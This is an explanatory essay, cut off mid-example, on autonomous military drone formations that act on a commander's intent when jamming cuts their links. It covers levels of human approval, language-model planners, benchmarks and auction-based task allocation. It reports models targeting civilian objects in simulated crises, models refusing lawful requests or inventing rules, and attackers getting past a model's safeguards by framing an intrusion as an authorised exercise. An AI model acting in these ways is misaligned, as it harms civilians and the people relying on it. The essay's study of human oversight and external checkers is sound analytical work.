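# Autonomous military formations that act on a commander's intent without communications, and the question of human approval

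## What an autonomous formation is and what human approval means

An autonomous formation is a group of uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles or vessels that share information and coordinate as a unit without a person steering each one. Armies want such formations because enemy jamming keeps cutting the radio links between operators and machines, and because a force that needs a soldier to control every machine runs out of soldiers. The idea reached a wide public in March 2026, when *Foreign Affairs* published *The autonomous battlefield and why the U.S. military isn't ready for it*, an essay by David Petraeus, a retired US general and former CIA director, and Isaac C. Flanagan. They predicted that autonomous systems would very soon stop operating one by one and would in time form units the size of a platoon or even a battalion. They added that "the side that waits for human approval before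 acting will lose."

*Bivši šef CIA otkrio šta nas čeka 2030*, a Serbian news article published by Kurir in October 2026, calls that last sentence Petraeus's best-known message and retells it as a claim about approval before every move. Petraeus and Flanagan used the vaguer phrase "before acting". How much they claimed depends on what kind of unit they had in mind and, even more, on what counts as approval.

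### Units, intent and jamming

A US Army platoon has 16 to 44 soldiers under a lieutenant, and a battalion has 300 to 1,000 under a lieutenant colonel, according to the U.S. Army's *Corps and Division Operations*. Sizes differ between armies, and the reference publisher EBSCO puts a Soviet battalion at about 370. These figures count people and are a poor guide to the size of a formation of machines. Five hundred drones flying on one evening would match a battalion in number but have little else in common with it. A battalion can also sustain itself to some degree, and the U.S. Department of War's *Military Units* describes it as capable of independent operations of limited scope and duration.

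Petraeus and Flanagan seem to mean the fuller kind of formation. Their essay, which QOSHE's *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026) reproduces in full, describes a formation that combines air, ground and maritime machines with sensors, weapons, mobility and protection. Lt. Gen. Robert Rasch, who then directed the US Army's office for rapid capabilities, explained the reasoning in Army Times' *US Army developing integrated formations of robots and humans* (2023). He said that neither soldiers nor systems fight alone, so the Army has to look at how technologies combine with human decisions across a whole unit. Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) summarises a progression towards such formations described by two retired Army leaders, Dave Rowland and Brian Hester. Soldiers start by operating individual systems, then supervise several, then coordinate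 mixed teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, and eventually command autonomous formations "through mission command".

In mission command, a commander states the aim and leaves subordinates to decide how to reach it. This relies on the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose, key tasks and desired end state, which lets subordinates adapt when orders no longer fit or cannot arrive. *ADP 6-0* (2019), the U.S. Army's manual on command, advises that an intent longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long, and that soldiers two levels down should easily remember it. The manual reprints an April 1864 letter in which Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up a Confederate army and push as far as possible into enemy country. Grant declined to supply a plan of campaign, preferring to "leave you free to execute it in your own way". Sherman replied within the week with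 a plan that showed he had understood Grant's intent.

The practice is older than radio, and slow communication was one reason for it. The Prussian chief of staff Helmuth von Moltke taught that no plan extends with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the main enemy force. The US Army's field regulations of 1905 advised against detailed instructions when the situation might change before orders arrived. A commander who loses communications today faces a similar problem. But under the manual, commanders who delegate authority remain responsible for how subordinates use it, and they should identify the decisions that nobody else may make. How much freedom they give subordinates depends, among other things, on risk, trust and legal and ethical ambiguity.

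Jamming is the transmission of radio noise or false signals to break a system's control link or satellite navigation. Noise drowns out the real signal, while a false signal can make a receiver calculate the wrong position. IEEE's *Jamming* uses the term for both. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, uses "jamming" only for noise and calls false signals "spoofing" in its *Electronic / Electromagnetic Counterspace Capabilities*. With either method, the operator may lose contact with the machine, which then follows its lost-link behaviour, the actions it was programmed to take when it can't reach its operator. It might circle, return home or carry on. Petraeus and Flanagan report that Ukrainian operators now routinely launch systems knowing that jamming or spoofing will hit the links within minutes.

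### From remote control to autonomy from launch

Petraeus and Flanagan place uncrewed weapons on a scale by how much they still need a human operator. At one end is remote control, where a person flies or drives the machine continuously over a communications link. Their example is the American Predator drone, which an operator in Nevada could pilot over Afghanistan. Most drones flying in Ukraine and most Ukrainian ground robots are still controlled this way.

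Using many machines together does not make a formation autonomous. In December 2024, near Kharkiv, Ukraine's 13th National Guard brigade launched what reports described as the first offensive operation conducted entirely with unmanned systems. Ground vehicles laid and cleared mines and fired on Russian positions while drones watched and bombed from above, and no soldier had to go forward in the initial assault. Pilots in separate locations watched shared video and sequenced every move by hand, and the machines did not communicate with one another.

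Further along the range, a person steers until the link fails, and onboard software then continues the mission until control returns or the mission ends. Small strike drones that a pilot flies through video goggles are moving in this direction. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army that draws on 38 interviews, describes how electronic warfare led to upgrades with autonomous terminal guidance, software that steers the last stretch of the flight. Electronic warfare also led to drones that unspool a fibre-optic cable behind them. Radio jammers cannot affect the cable, so the pilot stays in control to the end. Jamming is therefore a reason for autonomy, but not a conclusive one where a cable can reach.

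The far end is autonomy from launch, in which a system adapts its own actions within set limits from the start of a mission, not only after its link fails. A cruise missile on a fixed path to a fixed place does not qualify. Petraeus and Flanagan mean machines that coordinate with others in the formation, respond to changing conditions and choose among actions the commander has authorised. People monitor the mission and can redirect or abort it while communications hold. Petraeus and Flanagan concede that this exists "only in fledgling form", as thousands of individual drones with AI-assisted targeting among millions that pilots control remotely.

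Later in 2026, in РБК-Україна's *Екс-директор ЦРУ*, Petraeus told a Ukrainian interviewer that a system was being tested that, after launch, moves to its target without further human intervention and does what it was programmed to do. This is less than the essay's definition requires. A lone drone has no formation to coordinate with, and it is unclear from Petraeus's description whether it adapts to anything on the way. Such a system may not be very new, since Milley and Schmidt, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and a former head of Google, refer to an autonomous Turkish-made drone in Libya in 2020.

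### In, on and out of the loop

Who may fire is a separate question from who steers. The usual terms for it describe a person's role at the moment of an engagement, which is a single use of a weapon against a target. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each engagement before it happens. One example is a counter-drone turret that soldiers recently tried out at Fort Bragg, in an exercise with drone swarms and autonomous trucks. Military Times reports that its effector, the part that acts on the target, was human-authorised. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a *human out of the loop*, the system acts and no person can approve or stop the engagement at that moment.

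A vehicle can drive itself but fire only when a person approves. A person can also pick the target and leave the attack to software. Philip Breedlove, a retired general who was NATO's supreme commander in Europe, told The Cipher Brief that with Ukraine's more sophisticated naval drones, a human tells the machine what to lock on to, and the machine then manoeuvres to survive the approach.

Losing the communications link affects the two supervised arrangements differently. A weapon that needs human approval for each engagement cannot fire, because the approval cannot reach it. A weapon that fires unless a human stops it will keep firing, unless it is programmed to stop when the link is lost. If it keeps firing, the human has gone from being on the loop to being out of it without anyone deciding on the change. An army can therefore truthfully describe its weapons as under human supervision and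 still lose that supervision whenever the enemy jams the link.

The word "autonomous" does little to sort these cases, because people apply it to different things. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, uses "fully autonomous" for weapons that can use lethal force without any human supervision or intervention, and adds that such weapons are not new. Petraeus, as Kurir reports, uses the phrase for systems where a human still sets the mission and the machine carries it out. When The Cipher Brief's interviewer described nearly that arrangement to Breedlove, a drone that selects its own targets after launch, he replied that there are no truly autonomous weapons. A person, he said, chooses the area, teaches the machine to recognise the target and sets the logic for what, when and where to attack. US policy is closer to Petraeus's usage, since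 its definition requires only that the weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The two generals could agree on every fact about the same drone and still disagree about whether a decision someone made hours earlier, about targets in general, makes the later strike a human one.

### Approving a mission, a class of targets or a single engagement

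In a hypothetical case, a major sends a patrol of twelve uncrewed machines, some flying and some on tracks, along a valley road for one night. At two in the morning the patrol destroys an armoured vehicle. The next day an investigator asks whether a human approved the strike, and the major says yes.

Suppose the major approved *the mission*, a patrol of this valley during set hours with a general instruction to keep enemy forces off the road. Software classified whatever the patrol met as enemy or not enemy. The major's yes is true in the sense that armed machines were in the valley on human orders. But the major never considered whether armoured vehicles were proper targets there, or whether this particular vehicle was.

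Suppose instead that the major approved a *class of targets*, namely armoured vehicles moving along that stretch of road before dawn, after studying who normally uses it. This is advance authorisation, which means approving a class of targets before a mission, within limits of place, time and circumstance. The major judged the category, but software determined whether the object on the road belonged to it.

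Or suppose an operator looked at the patrol's picture of this vehicle and approved *the single engagement*. This is the only case in which a person approved attacking that particular vehicle.

The difference matters when something unexpected happens. Breedlove worries that a weapon may fail to recognize a bus full of schoolchildren about to pass the target, even though its sensors are far better than human eyes. An operator approving that single engagement has a chance of noticing the bus, if the picture is good and there is time to look. If the major approved a class of targets, the bus is safe only if someone anticipated civilian traffic and wrote a limit that covers it. If the major approved only the mission, the children's safety depends on whatever the developers built in, perhaps years earlier and for different conditions.

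Petraeus and Flanagan draw the same distinction in an example from the essay that QOSHE reproduces. A commander might authorise strikes on enemy armoured vehicles moving within a defined corridor but require human confirmation before any engagement within 500 metres of a hospital or school. A person therefore approves a class of targets in the corridor, but must approve each engagement near a hospital or school individually. If jamming has cut the link, nobody can confirm an engagement, and the formation either holds its fire or breaks the rule.

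This distinction makes Petraeus and Flanagan's famous sentence less sweeping. Commanders approve a mission or a class of targets before launch, so a formation doesn't wait for that approval in battle. Only approval of each engagement can keep it waiting. Petraeus and Flanagan expect the winning side to give up this real-time approval as its general practice, with commanders instead specifying in advance what the machines may and may not do. Whether waiting loses battles is a separate question about time and tactics, so a reader can accept the distinction and still doubt the forecast.

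They do leave some judgements to people, including when a conflict should escalate, how to deal with civilians, and whether a strike would help or harm the political aims of the war. The Serbian retelling turns this into a principle that decisions about life and death should stay human, which goes well beyond what they wrote. Several years earlier, in Axios' *Automated weapons could be the next frontier in global war*, Petraeus had warned that "we might be doomed" if people allowed technology to start making big decisions on its own. The essay conflicts with that warning less than it first appears to, because it still leaves the big decisions to people, though it no longer counts an ordinary strike on an armoured vehicle among them.

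Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, has made a stricter promise, that humans will always make the final decisions about which targets to strike and when, according to Mondo's *Jezivo upozorenje bivšeg šefa CIA*, a Montenegrin news report. When a person approves only a class of targets, the machine chooses the individual targets and the time of each strike. Taken literally, Cooper's promise requires a person to approve each engagement, so a formation that has lost its communications could keep it only by not shooting.

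## Turning a commander's intent into instructions for machines

A commander who approves a mission before launch has to put everything that matters into the instructions before launch too. This is manageable with soldiers because they fill in a great deal that nobody writes down. Captain Thomas Enloe, a US Air Force engineer, notes in *Designing for Doctrine*, an essay on drone swarms, that nobody has to tell a pilot in formation to avoid hitting the flight lead. A pilot who loses satellite navigation can also follow a coastline or navigate by the stars.

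Subordinates also work out what an order is for. Sherman could plan a campaign from Grant's letter because he knew what the campaign had to achieve. A lieutenant ordered to hold a bridge until a convoy crosses will see no reason to hold it once the convoy takes another road. Subordinates also reject readings that no commander could have meant. A patrol ordered to clear a road of vehicles does not fire on an ambulance or on its own tow truck.

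### What a machine can take from an order

Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett, who leads a research team at the US Army Cyber Institute, proposes in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that drones carry a version of the commander's intent and fall back on it when jamming cuts them off from their operators. He focuses on the key tasks, which Army doctrine describes as the significant activities a force must perform to reach the desired end state. Many key tasks are discrete and well defined, so software can turn them into instructions. The drones can also carry the end state and some of the facts a commander needs, such as the locations of particular enemy systems or friendly units. Corbett offers no equivalent for the purpose of the operation, which people rely on when they improvise.

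Petraeus and Flanagan want much more in the instructions. In the essay that QOSHE reproduces, commanders specify what success looks like, exactly which actions the machines may and may not take, and what to do in unforeseen conditions. Commanders also set geographic boundaries, time limits, targets and abort criteria, and plan for the loss of communications. Some actions carry conditions, such as the 500-metre rule around hospitals and schools. Petraeus and Flanagan add that commanders must build in fail-safes and never assume they exist.

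Even the 500-metre rule, which is a single number, requires a map that shows every hospital, including a clinic that moved into a cellar last week. The machine also needs to know its own position and the target's. The jamming that cuts the link may also disrupt satellite navigation, and a 200-metre error could turn the 500-metre limit into a 300-metre one. Nobody can list unanticipated conditions in advance, so a commander can only write a default for them, such as hold, turn back or carry on. The machine would then respond in the same way to a broken camera and a column of refugees.

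### One reconnaissance order, from paragraph to table

In Corbett's fictional example, a ground unit has to find and destroy certain enemy systems, which planners have ranked by importance and expect to find in several marked areas. The unit launches small camera drones, but jamming soon cuts them off from their operators. The drones revert to the key tasks loaded before the flight, visiting the marked areas in order and comparing camera images with the list of enemy systems. A drone that finds a match estimates its position without satellite navigation and flies back towards the place where it lost the link until it can transmit. The operator then sends it out again with the same intent or a new one. Corbett says the techniques for this exist, but no single military system combines them.

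Suppose the unit received this order in ordinary military prose: *The brigade crosses the river at first light. Enemy rocket launchers must not be able to hit the crossing. Search the three woods west of the village, find the launchers, and get their positions to our artillery before the crossing begins.* The table turns this invented order into tasks and limits. The rows on tasks, priorities, end state and lost links follow Corbett's scenario, and the rest follow the items Petraeus and Flanagan list.

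| Part of the order | What the drone receives | What a human scout would add |
|---|---|---|
| Key task | Visit woods 1, 2 and 3 in that order and look for the listed launcher types | Checks the barn beside wood 2, because fresh tracks lead there |
| Priorities | Report the most important type first | Reports a minefield on the approach, though nobody listed mines |
| End state | Finish when the operator's station confirms a position | Knows that a position arriving after the crossing is worth little |
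| Boundary | Stay inside an outline on the map | Asks to go further when the launchers have just left the area |
| Time limit | Stop searching shortly before first light | Keeps looking if the crossing slips by two hours |
| Permitted actions | Fly, film, store, transmit | Talks to a farmer |
| Prohibited actions | Use no weapon; stay away from the village | Stays away from the new aid station in wood 3 as well |
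| Lost link | Continue with this list; after a find, return towards the last place with a link | Avoids leading the enemy back to the command post |
| Abort criteria | Return if power runs low or the position estimate becomes too uncertain | Takes a risk if the crossing depends on it |
| Anything else | Store the image, label it unknown, return | Sees families sheltering in the wood and reports that before anything else |

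Most of the right-hand column requires no special insight. Much of it follows from the sentence about protecting the crossing, which has no row in the table because it doesn't tell the drone to do anything specific. A drone that follows only the middle column could complete its mission and still fail the brigade. It might report three convincing dummy launchers and go home, or search an empty wood until the last permitted minute while the launchers sit 50 metres outside the outline. The middle column also doesn't settle whether a drone that finds one launcher in wood 1 should return at once or search the other two woods first. An officer could add lines to deal with that choice and with dummies, but each new line covers only a case that somebody thought of in advance.

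### Order languages, local rules and language models

A person or a program has to write the middle column. Researchers on military simulation have spent decades designing formal languages for orders. *Conceptual Requirements for Command and Control Languages* (Tolk, Blais and colleagues, 2009) sets out what such a language needs. The core of the language is a scheme that armed forces share worldwide: who does what, where, when and why. If the recipient can plan, the "what" can be a single term, and the recipient decides how to do it. German officers call this *Auftragstaktik*, the ancestor of mission command. If the recipient is a robot that can't plan, the sender may have to break the term down into steps that the robot can execute directly.

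People read a prohibition such as "do not cross phase line alpha" as a limit on everything else they do, but a machine needs it as a separate task, which Tolk and colleagues call a negative task. They also propose a decision matrix, a table that gives the next activity for each combination of current activity and new event. For example, if a unit is answering one call for artillery fire and another arrives, the next activity is to check which has priority.

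Time and place are fairly easy to express in this way, because logicians and geographers had already worked out the possible relations between events and between regions. Conditions about the state of an operation are much harder. Tolk and colleagues give the example of an attack that may start only if the logistical situation is sufficient. A machine needs "sufficient" defined as amounts of fuel and ammunition, but the fuel needed depends on terrain, weather and the type of operation, and the ammunition needed depends on the enemy and on how well trained the troops are. Reports from the field are similarly hard to encode. A message about roughly a dozen soldiers, "likely hostile", can be read in several ways, but a machine has to store it in a form with only one meaning.

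Hieb and Schade, whom Tolk and colleagues credit with much of the work on representing intent, tried to formalise the "why" as well. *Formalizing command intent through development of a command and control grammar* argues that a formal language can convey a commander's goals if it is based on a linguistic grammar rather than a database format. C2SIM, the current standard for exchanging orders between command systems and simulations, is less ambitious. According to the Dutch research organisation TNO, it defines what information the systems must exchange and leaves the implementation to them. Two machines that follow the standard should interpret an order the same way, but both could still act on it badly.

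Enloe starts from the individual drone instead. In a drone light show, one central system constantly tells every aircraft where to be, and the display depends on it. A flock of birds has no central controller. In Craig Reynolds's "boid" model, a computer simulation of flocking, each member avoids collisions, regulates its speed and stays close to the others, and the flock's movement emerges from these three behaviours. Enloe argues that swarms built on such local rules could take mission-type orders and keep operating after losing members or communications. Commanders would steer them through the size of the swarm, fuel limits, preset manoeuvres and directives such as going around a neutral country's airspace. He accepts that the execution may be less precise. A bigger drawback is that the rules don't include the mission's purpose, so a swarm can follow them correctly while flying over the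 wrong area.

Language models could remove the translation work, because a commander can write to them in ordinary sentences. In *COA-GPT* (2024), a project sponsored by the US Army Research Laboratory, a language model drafted courses of action from mission information, and staff corrected them in plain language until they settled on a plan. *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments*, by Cladera, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025), describes field tests with a flying robot and a wheeled one, both unarmed. The robots built a map as they went and shared it when they could, and a planner based on a language model used the map and the instruction to decide what to do. The system handled seven different missions in everyday language, over distances of up to about a kilometre, and adjusted when people changed the instruction midway.

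The company Scout AI has done something similar with explosives. According to TechSpot, staff at a closed military test in California typed a command phrase, and a model with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour) planned the mission. It passed parts of the mission to models of about 10 billion parameters on a ground vehicle and on drones, which found and destroyed a target. A successful demonstration shows that the method can work, but measuring how often a model misreads an order requires tests with many orders and a marking scheme.

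### How often language models misread orders

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed marking scheme so far. It presents ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents of the kind a planning staff receives, some of them incomplete or contradictory. Planning experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for a good analysis, and twenty models wrote briefs. The best model met 62% of the requirements. On average, models supplied 58% of the points that a single document stated outright, 49% of those that required combining several facts, and 33% of those that no document stated and the model had to infer.

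Omissions made up about 60% of the failures. In one crisis the documents named seven partner governments, but a brief mentioned only "willing regional partners". The same brief listed a hostile regime's weaknesses but did not explain how the commander's approach, protecting civilians, would exploit them. Models did fairly well at extracting constraints (72%) and badly at anticipating the decisions a commander would face later (38%). This suggests that, for the reconnaissance order, a model could fill in the boundary and the prohibitions reasonably well but would struggle most with the last row of the table.

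No human staff wrote briefs for the test, so there is no human score to compare with the 62%. An AI model did the marking. On items where a majority of four trained planners agreed, its marks matched theirs 78% of the time. The planners split evenly on 26 of 190 judgements, so competent officers would disagree about some of the missing points.

A jammed vehicle also can't use a large model in a distant data centre. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested whether models' military decisions comply with the law. Claude Opus 4.6, a large model, scored 92%, while Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough for a portable device, scored 31%. Even the large models sometimes misjudged proportionality, the question of whether civilian harm is excessive for the military gain, when several tactical aims competed. Scout AI's design eases the problem by having the large model plan and the small ones execute. But if the plan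 stops fitting after the link is lost, which is the situation a commander's intent is written for, the weaker models have to replan.

Some models also act in ways that would be unacceptable from a lieutenant. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, and all three targeted civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. The scores in *WARBENCH* suggest that the best newer models do better. The opposite fault, excessive caution, persists. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark based on military doctrine, found that some models refused lawful requests, while others invented rules to justify their actions. In *MA-Bench*, the content filter of Claude Fable 5.1 cut off every brief on one crisis and four out of five on another. Commanders would have to plan for formations that stop for such reasons, as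 well as for formations that go too far.

### A drone that chose its target inside a human-drawn map

Machines can also select targets without interpreting any orders. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) and other technology reports from September 2026 describe a Swedish test from the previous winter. The test used a loitering munition, a weapon that searches an area before it strikes, made by BAE Systems Bofors and running software from the start-up Scaleout Systems. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, after a person pressed a button to start the mission, the drone spent about 200 seconds on reconnaissance, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest among the objects it had detected, flew there and dropped an explosive. The flight took less than 320 seconds and needed no communications, though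 a pilot stood by as a fail-safe.

NATO's part in this was small. Its DIANA programme, which supports start-ups, gave a Scaleout project 100,000 euros, training and access to test sites, and NATO has placed no order. People drew the map and set the parameters, which called for an armoured engineering vehicle. The drone "picked its own target" only in the sense that it decided which object inside the map best fitted that description. People had therefore authorised a class of targets in advance, within a boundary, which corresponds to three or four rows of the table above. The demonstration shows that software can carry out those rows without a communications link. It doesn't test whether the rows express what a commander wants, because the organisers of a demonstration decide what stands inside the map.

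On 6 July 2026, a small winged Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the wreckage killed three civilians. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that Ukrainian investigators believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target of such drones. Even if they are right, the choice of target was only part of what went wrong, because a list of permitted targets cannot control where wreckage falls when a drone crashes on the way.

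### Checking each action against the authority granted

Limits loaded before launch help only if something enforces them during the mission. Burak Oktenli, who studies authority in autonomous systems, argues in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute that something outside the AI should enforce them. As a warning, he cites a cyberattack that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. State-linked attackers got past a model's safeguards by presenting the work as an authorised defensive exercise, and the model then carried out most of an intrusion against roughly thirty organisations.

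Under Oktenli's design, a separate mechanism that the AI cannot alter compares each proposed action with the authority the commander granted. Before a high-stakes action, the system pauses for a fixed time and aborts if authorisation doesn't arrive. The authority an action needs depends on what it affects. The machine might reposition itself or collect more sensor data freely, while a strike that risks irreversible harm, such as one near protected civilian infrastructure, needs a person's explicit approval. The operator has four outcomes to understand: act, hand to a human, hold, or abort. *ARMOR 2025* similarly recommends a separate checker that tests a model's output against doctrine and escalates doubtful cases to a person.

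This would make language-model planners considerably safer to use. If the planner misread the river-crossing order and proposed a flight over the village, the checker would block it, whatever the reason for the mistake. The checker offers less protection against errors in perception. If the camera software labels a bus as an armoured vehicle, the checker treats a strike on the bus as authorised and lets it through. Oktenli wants the system to turn to a human whenever trust in its inputs drops, which would catch a blurred image but not a wrong label assigned with high confidence.

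He also points out that steps which each look harmless can add up to serious harm, and that a control which checks them one at a time will miss it. His remedies mostly grade individual actions by their stakes, so they only partly solve this problem. For example, the reconnaissance drone flies, films and transmits, all of which any checker would allow, but the result is artillery fire on a wood. Under jamming, only two of the four outcomes, holding and aborting, remain for actions that need a person's approval. Oktenli intends this because he wants the system to default to inaction when something fails. But Petraeus and Flanagan value autonomous formations partly because they can keep attacking when links fail, and a formation with Oktenli's checks would hold back from the strikes that matter most.

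### How far the comparison with mission command holds

Petraeus and Flanagan compare this to the way commanders delegate to trusted subordinates, though they say software needs far more rigorous planning in advance. In *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), Michael, then a US Air Force major at the Army's staff college, takes the comparison further. He considers the seven principles of mission command a wise approach to employing such weapons because they keep the commander as the ultimate decision-maker and centre on people and trust. The comparison fits on the commander's side, where the aim, limits and responsibility stay the same.

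A machine is harder to compare to a human subordinate when it comes to trust. Michael cites a survey by Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider of US troops who direct air strikes. The troops regarded drones as riskier and less trustworthy than crewed aircraft, although those with more experience of drones were more likely to prefer them. Experience can therefore build confidence in a machine, but these troops were judging aircraft that a human pilot controlled remotely. A commander trusts a lieutenant after watching her handle situations that nobody planned for, whereas a software test record shows how often the system behaved well under conditions like those of the tests. The record is least informative about unplanned situations, which are the reason for having an intent at all.

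Shared understanding is even harder to achieve. Grant could judge from Sherman's reply whether Sherman had understood him. A planner in the style of *COA-GPT* allows something similar, since officers can read its plan and correct it before launch. They learn what the machine will do if things go roughly as expected, but much less about what it will do once the plan has failed and the link is gone. Scale makes this worse, because twelve drones with the same software may all misinterpret an order in the same way, which twelve lieutenants would rarely do. A lieutenant can also object to an order or refuse it, which matters for the legality of advance authorisation.

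Corbett's practical answer to such worries is to keep the tasks narrow. A drone sent to look for listed launchers in three woods and bring back their positions doesn't need to understand why the brigade is crossing a river. Corbett acknowledges that such a drone can contribute to harm, since other units will probably fire on the coordinates it delivers. But people receive the report before anyone fires, so they have a chance to notice if the "launcher" is a tractor. This is persuasive for reconnaissance, though it causes delay, because the drone has to fly back into communications range before it can report, and by then the launcher may have moved.

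This answer becomes less convincing as the machines are given more to do. Corbett criticises existing autonomous systems for needing a rigid mission plan that they can't modify, and a list of closed tasks is a better plan but still a rigid one. Petraeus and Flanagan want autonomy from launch, which can't be written as a closed task such as visiting three woods. The machine would have to infer what the commander would want now. The models in *MA-Bench* were right about a third of the time on points that no document stated.

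## How a formation keeps working when its links are cut

Tasks and limits loaded before launch are useful only if the machines can still navigate, recognise what they are looking for and avoid duplicating one another's work. That depends on which radio signals the enemy has jammed. A formation uses radio to get orders from the commander, to pass messages between its machines and to pick up signals from navigation satellites, and jamming can block any one of these while leaving the other two working.

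### What each loss disables

The *link to the commander* carries approvals, new orders and recalls to the formation, and carries its reports back. It often fails first, since the operator may be many kilometres away while the jammer is close to the machines. Without it, the formation can still fly, search and coordinate, but nobody can approve an engagement, tell the machines that the plan has changed or hear what they have found.

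The machines in a formation coordinate through the links between them. Two drones a few hundred metres apart may receive each other's signals well when neither can receive the operator's, and a drone that still reaches the operator can relay messages for the others. If the links between machines fail, each drone can continue with its own instructions, but two may search the same wood while the next wood goes unsearched. Drones flying close together also no longer get warning of each other's next move.

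*Satellite navigation* gives each machine its position. Without a substitute for it, a machine can't stay inside a mapped boundary, its reports carry the wrong coordinates, and it may be unable to go home. In *GCS Failsafe does not work (for me)*, a thread on the user forum of the open-source autopilot ArduPilot, a respondent says that a drone needs a position estimate to return to its launch point and will normally land if it has none. Landing in enemy territory gives the enemy the drone. A convincing false signal can do more damage than noise, because software can detect a missing position but not a wrong one, so it won't start a fallback.

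### Position, recognition and a shared picture

A machine without satellite navigation can estimate its position from its last known position and its measured speed and direction since then. This method is called dead reckoning, and its small errors accumulate. A drone flying at 15 metres per second with a compass error of two degrees drifts sideways by about half a metre every second. After ten minutes it is more than 300 metres from its estimated position.

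Cameras can slow the drift by tracking how the ground moves underneath. Software can also remove it temporarily by matching a river bend or a road junction in the images with a stored map. Matching works badly over snow, water or open fields, and where shelling has made the map outdated. A drone can also correct its position estimate by measuring its distance from a teammate whose estimate is more reliable, but only while the two can communicate.

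Jamming affects object recognition less directly. The software, trained on labelled images, assigns a label and a confidence score to whatever the camera sees, and jamming can't stop it because it runs on board. But jamming does prevent the operator from checking the image and a second drone from reporting what the object looks like from the other side.

When a link is weak, a formation has to choose what information to share. A short message giving an object's type, place and time needs far less capacity than live video. Stone's *Comms down?* describes a project to manage this for mixed teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft, run by DARPA (the US military's advanced research agency), the Air Force Research Laboratory and the company BAE Systems. The software ranked messages by importance and sent the most useful first. When two aircraft could not connect directly, it looked for a route through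 a third. The partners flew it seven times in 11 days.

Robots can also repair the network themselves. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) describes Team CoSTAR's exploration robots, which drop small radio relays as they advance and skip a drop if its coverage would largely overlap with that of an earlier one. A robot that has explored out of contact for a while stops exploring and moves towards an area with a strong signal. This takes time, and reconnecting takes longer when a team has broken up and its members don't know where the others went. *Multi-robot coordination for connectivity recovery after unpredictable environment changes* (2025) compares robots that must first search for one another with robots that go straight to their new places in a chain. The searching teams took much longer, especially when the surroundings had changed a lot.

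While machines are out of contact, their information about the situation diverges. *Task Allocation for Autonomous Machines using Computational Intelligence and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, explains that this leads to conflicts because each machine calculates the best division of work from different information. The team's plan can therefore be wrong even when each machine's calculation is correct for the data it has.

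### Dividing tasks by auction

One computer could hand out all the tasks, but then the whole formation would depend on that computer and on the links to it. An auction spreads the decision across the machines. Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, designed a version that needs no auctioneer. In a search it runs like this:

1. Each drone calculates a bid for every open area. The nearer the area, the higher the bid.
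2. The drone compares its bids with its own table of the highest bids so far, and claims the best area for which its bid would win.
3. It enters the claim in its table and transmits the changed line to any drone within range.
4. A drone that receives a line keeps whichever bid is higher, with a fixed rule for ties, and passes the update on.
5. A drone that finds a higher bid on its area gives the area up and goes back to step 2.
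6. The auction is over when the tables stop changing.

Step 4 matters most under jamming because drones forward one another's bids, so two drones that can't communicate directly can still settle a conflict through a third. Choi and colleagues proved that, under reasonable assumptions about how drones score tasks, the procedure ends with no two drones holding the same task. They also designed a version in which each drone bids for a sequence of tasks. A drone that loses one task in its sequence has to release the later ones too, since it calculated those bids assuming it would do the lost task first.

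Groups of robots that have no contact can't exchange bids. When some messages still get through, the effect depends on how many. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) measured this in 112,500 simulated missions in which four robots had to visit ten targets on an open grid. It compared six methods of dividing the work, including an auction for single targets and one for sequences of targets. In a separate test of planning alone, the sequence auction settled on a stable plan in 98 of 100 trials with perfect links, but in only 9 when half the messages were lost. With those losses, it reached a complete plan at some point in 35 trials, but in most of those the robots then changed it again.

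Two other methods produced a stable plan every time. In one, the robots send no bids, and each robot works out the assignment for the whole team by the same procedure, so robots with the same information reach the same answer. The planning test was ideal for this method because every robot began with complete information and stayed where it was. In full missions with poor links, robots missed some of their teammates' progress reports, and the method averaged 1.7 redundant visits per mission.

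The missions themselves still went fairly well. With the best method, the longest distance any robot had to travel rose by about 11% when 40% of messages were lost. However, Lott and Honary assumed that the messages robots use to avoid collisions always arrived, and an enemy's jammer would block those too.

The choice of auction also matters more as links get worse. *Auctions for multi-robot task allocation in communication limited environments* (Otte, Kuhlman and Sofge, 2020) compared six auctions that use an auctioneer, in simulation and on real four-rotor aircraft. Several performed about equally well with perfect communication but degraded in different ways as it worsened. Work can be duplicated when a drone receives its award but its acknowledgement is lost, because the auctioneer then also visits the place the drone was assigned. Repeating the list of winners in later rounds was an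 easy way to improve the result.

### Eight areas and a network that splits

Suppose four unarmed drones, A, B, C and D, are looking for missing hikers in eight areas. Their auction assigns areas 1 and 2 to A, 3 and 4 to B, 5 and 6 to C, and 7 and 8 to D, so the drones visit each area once.

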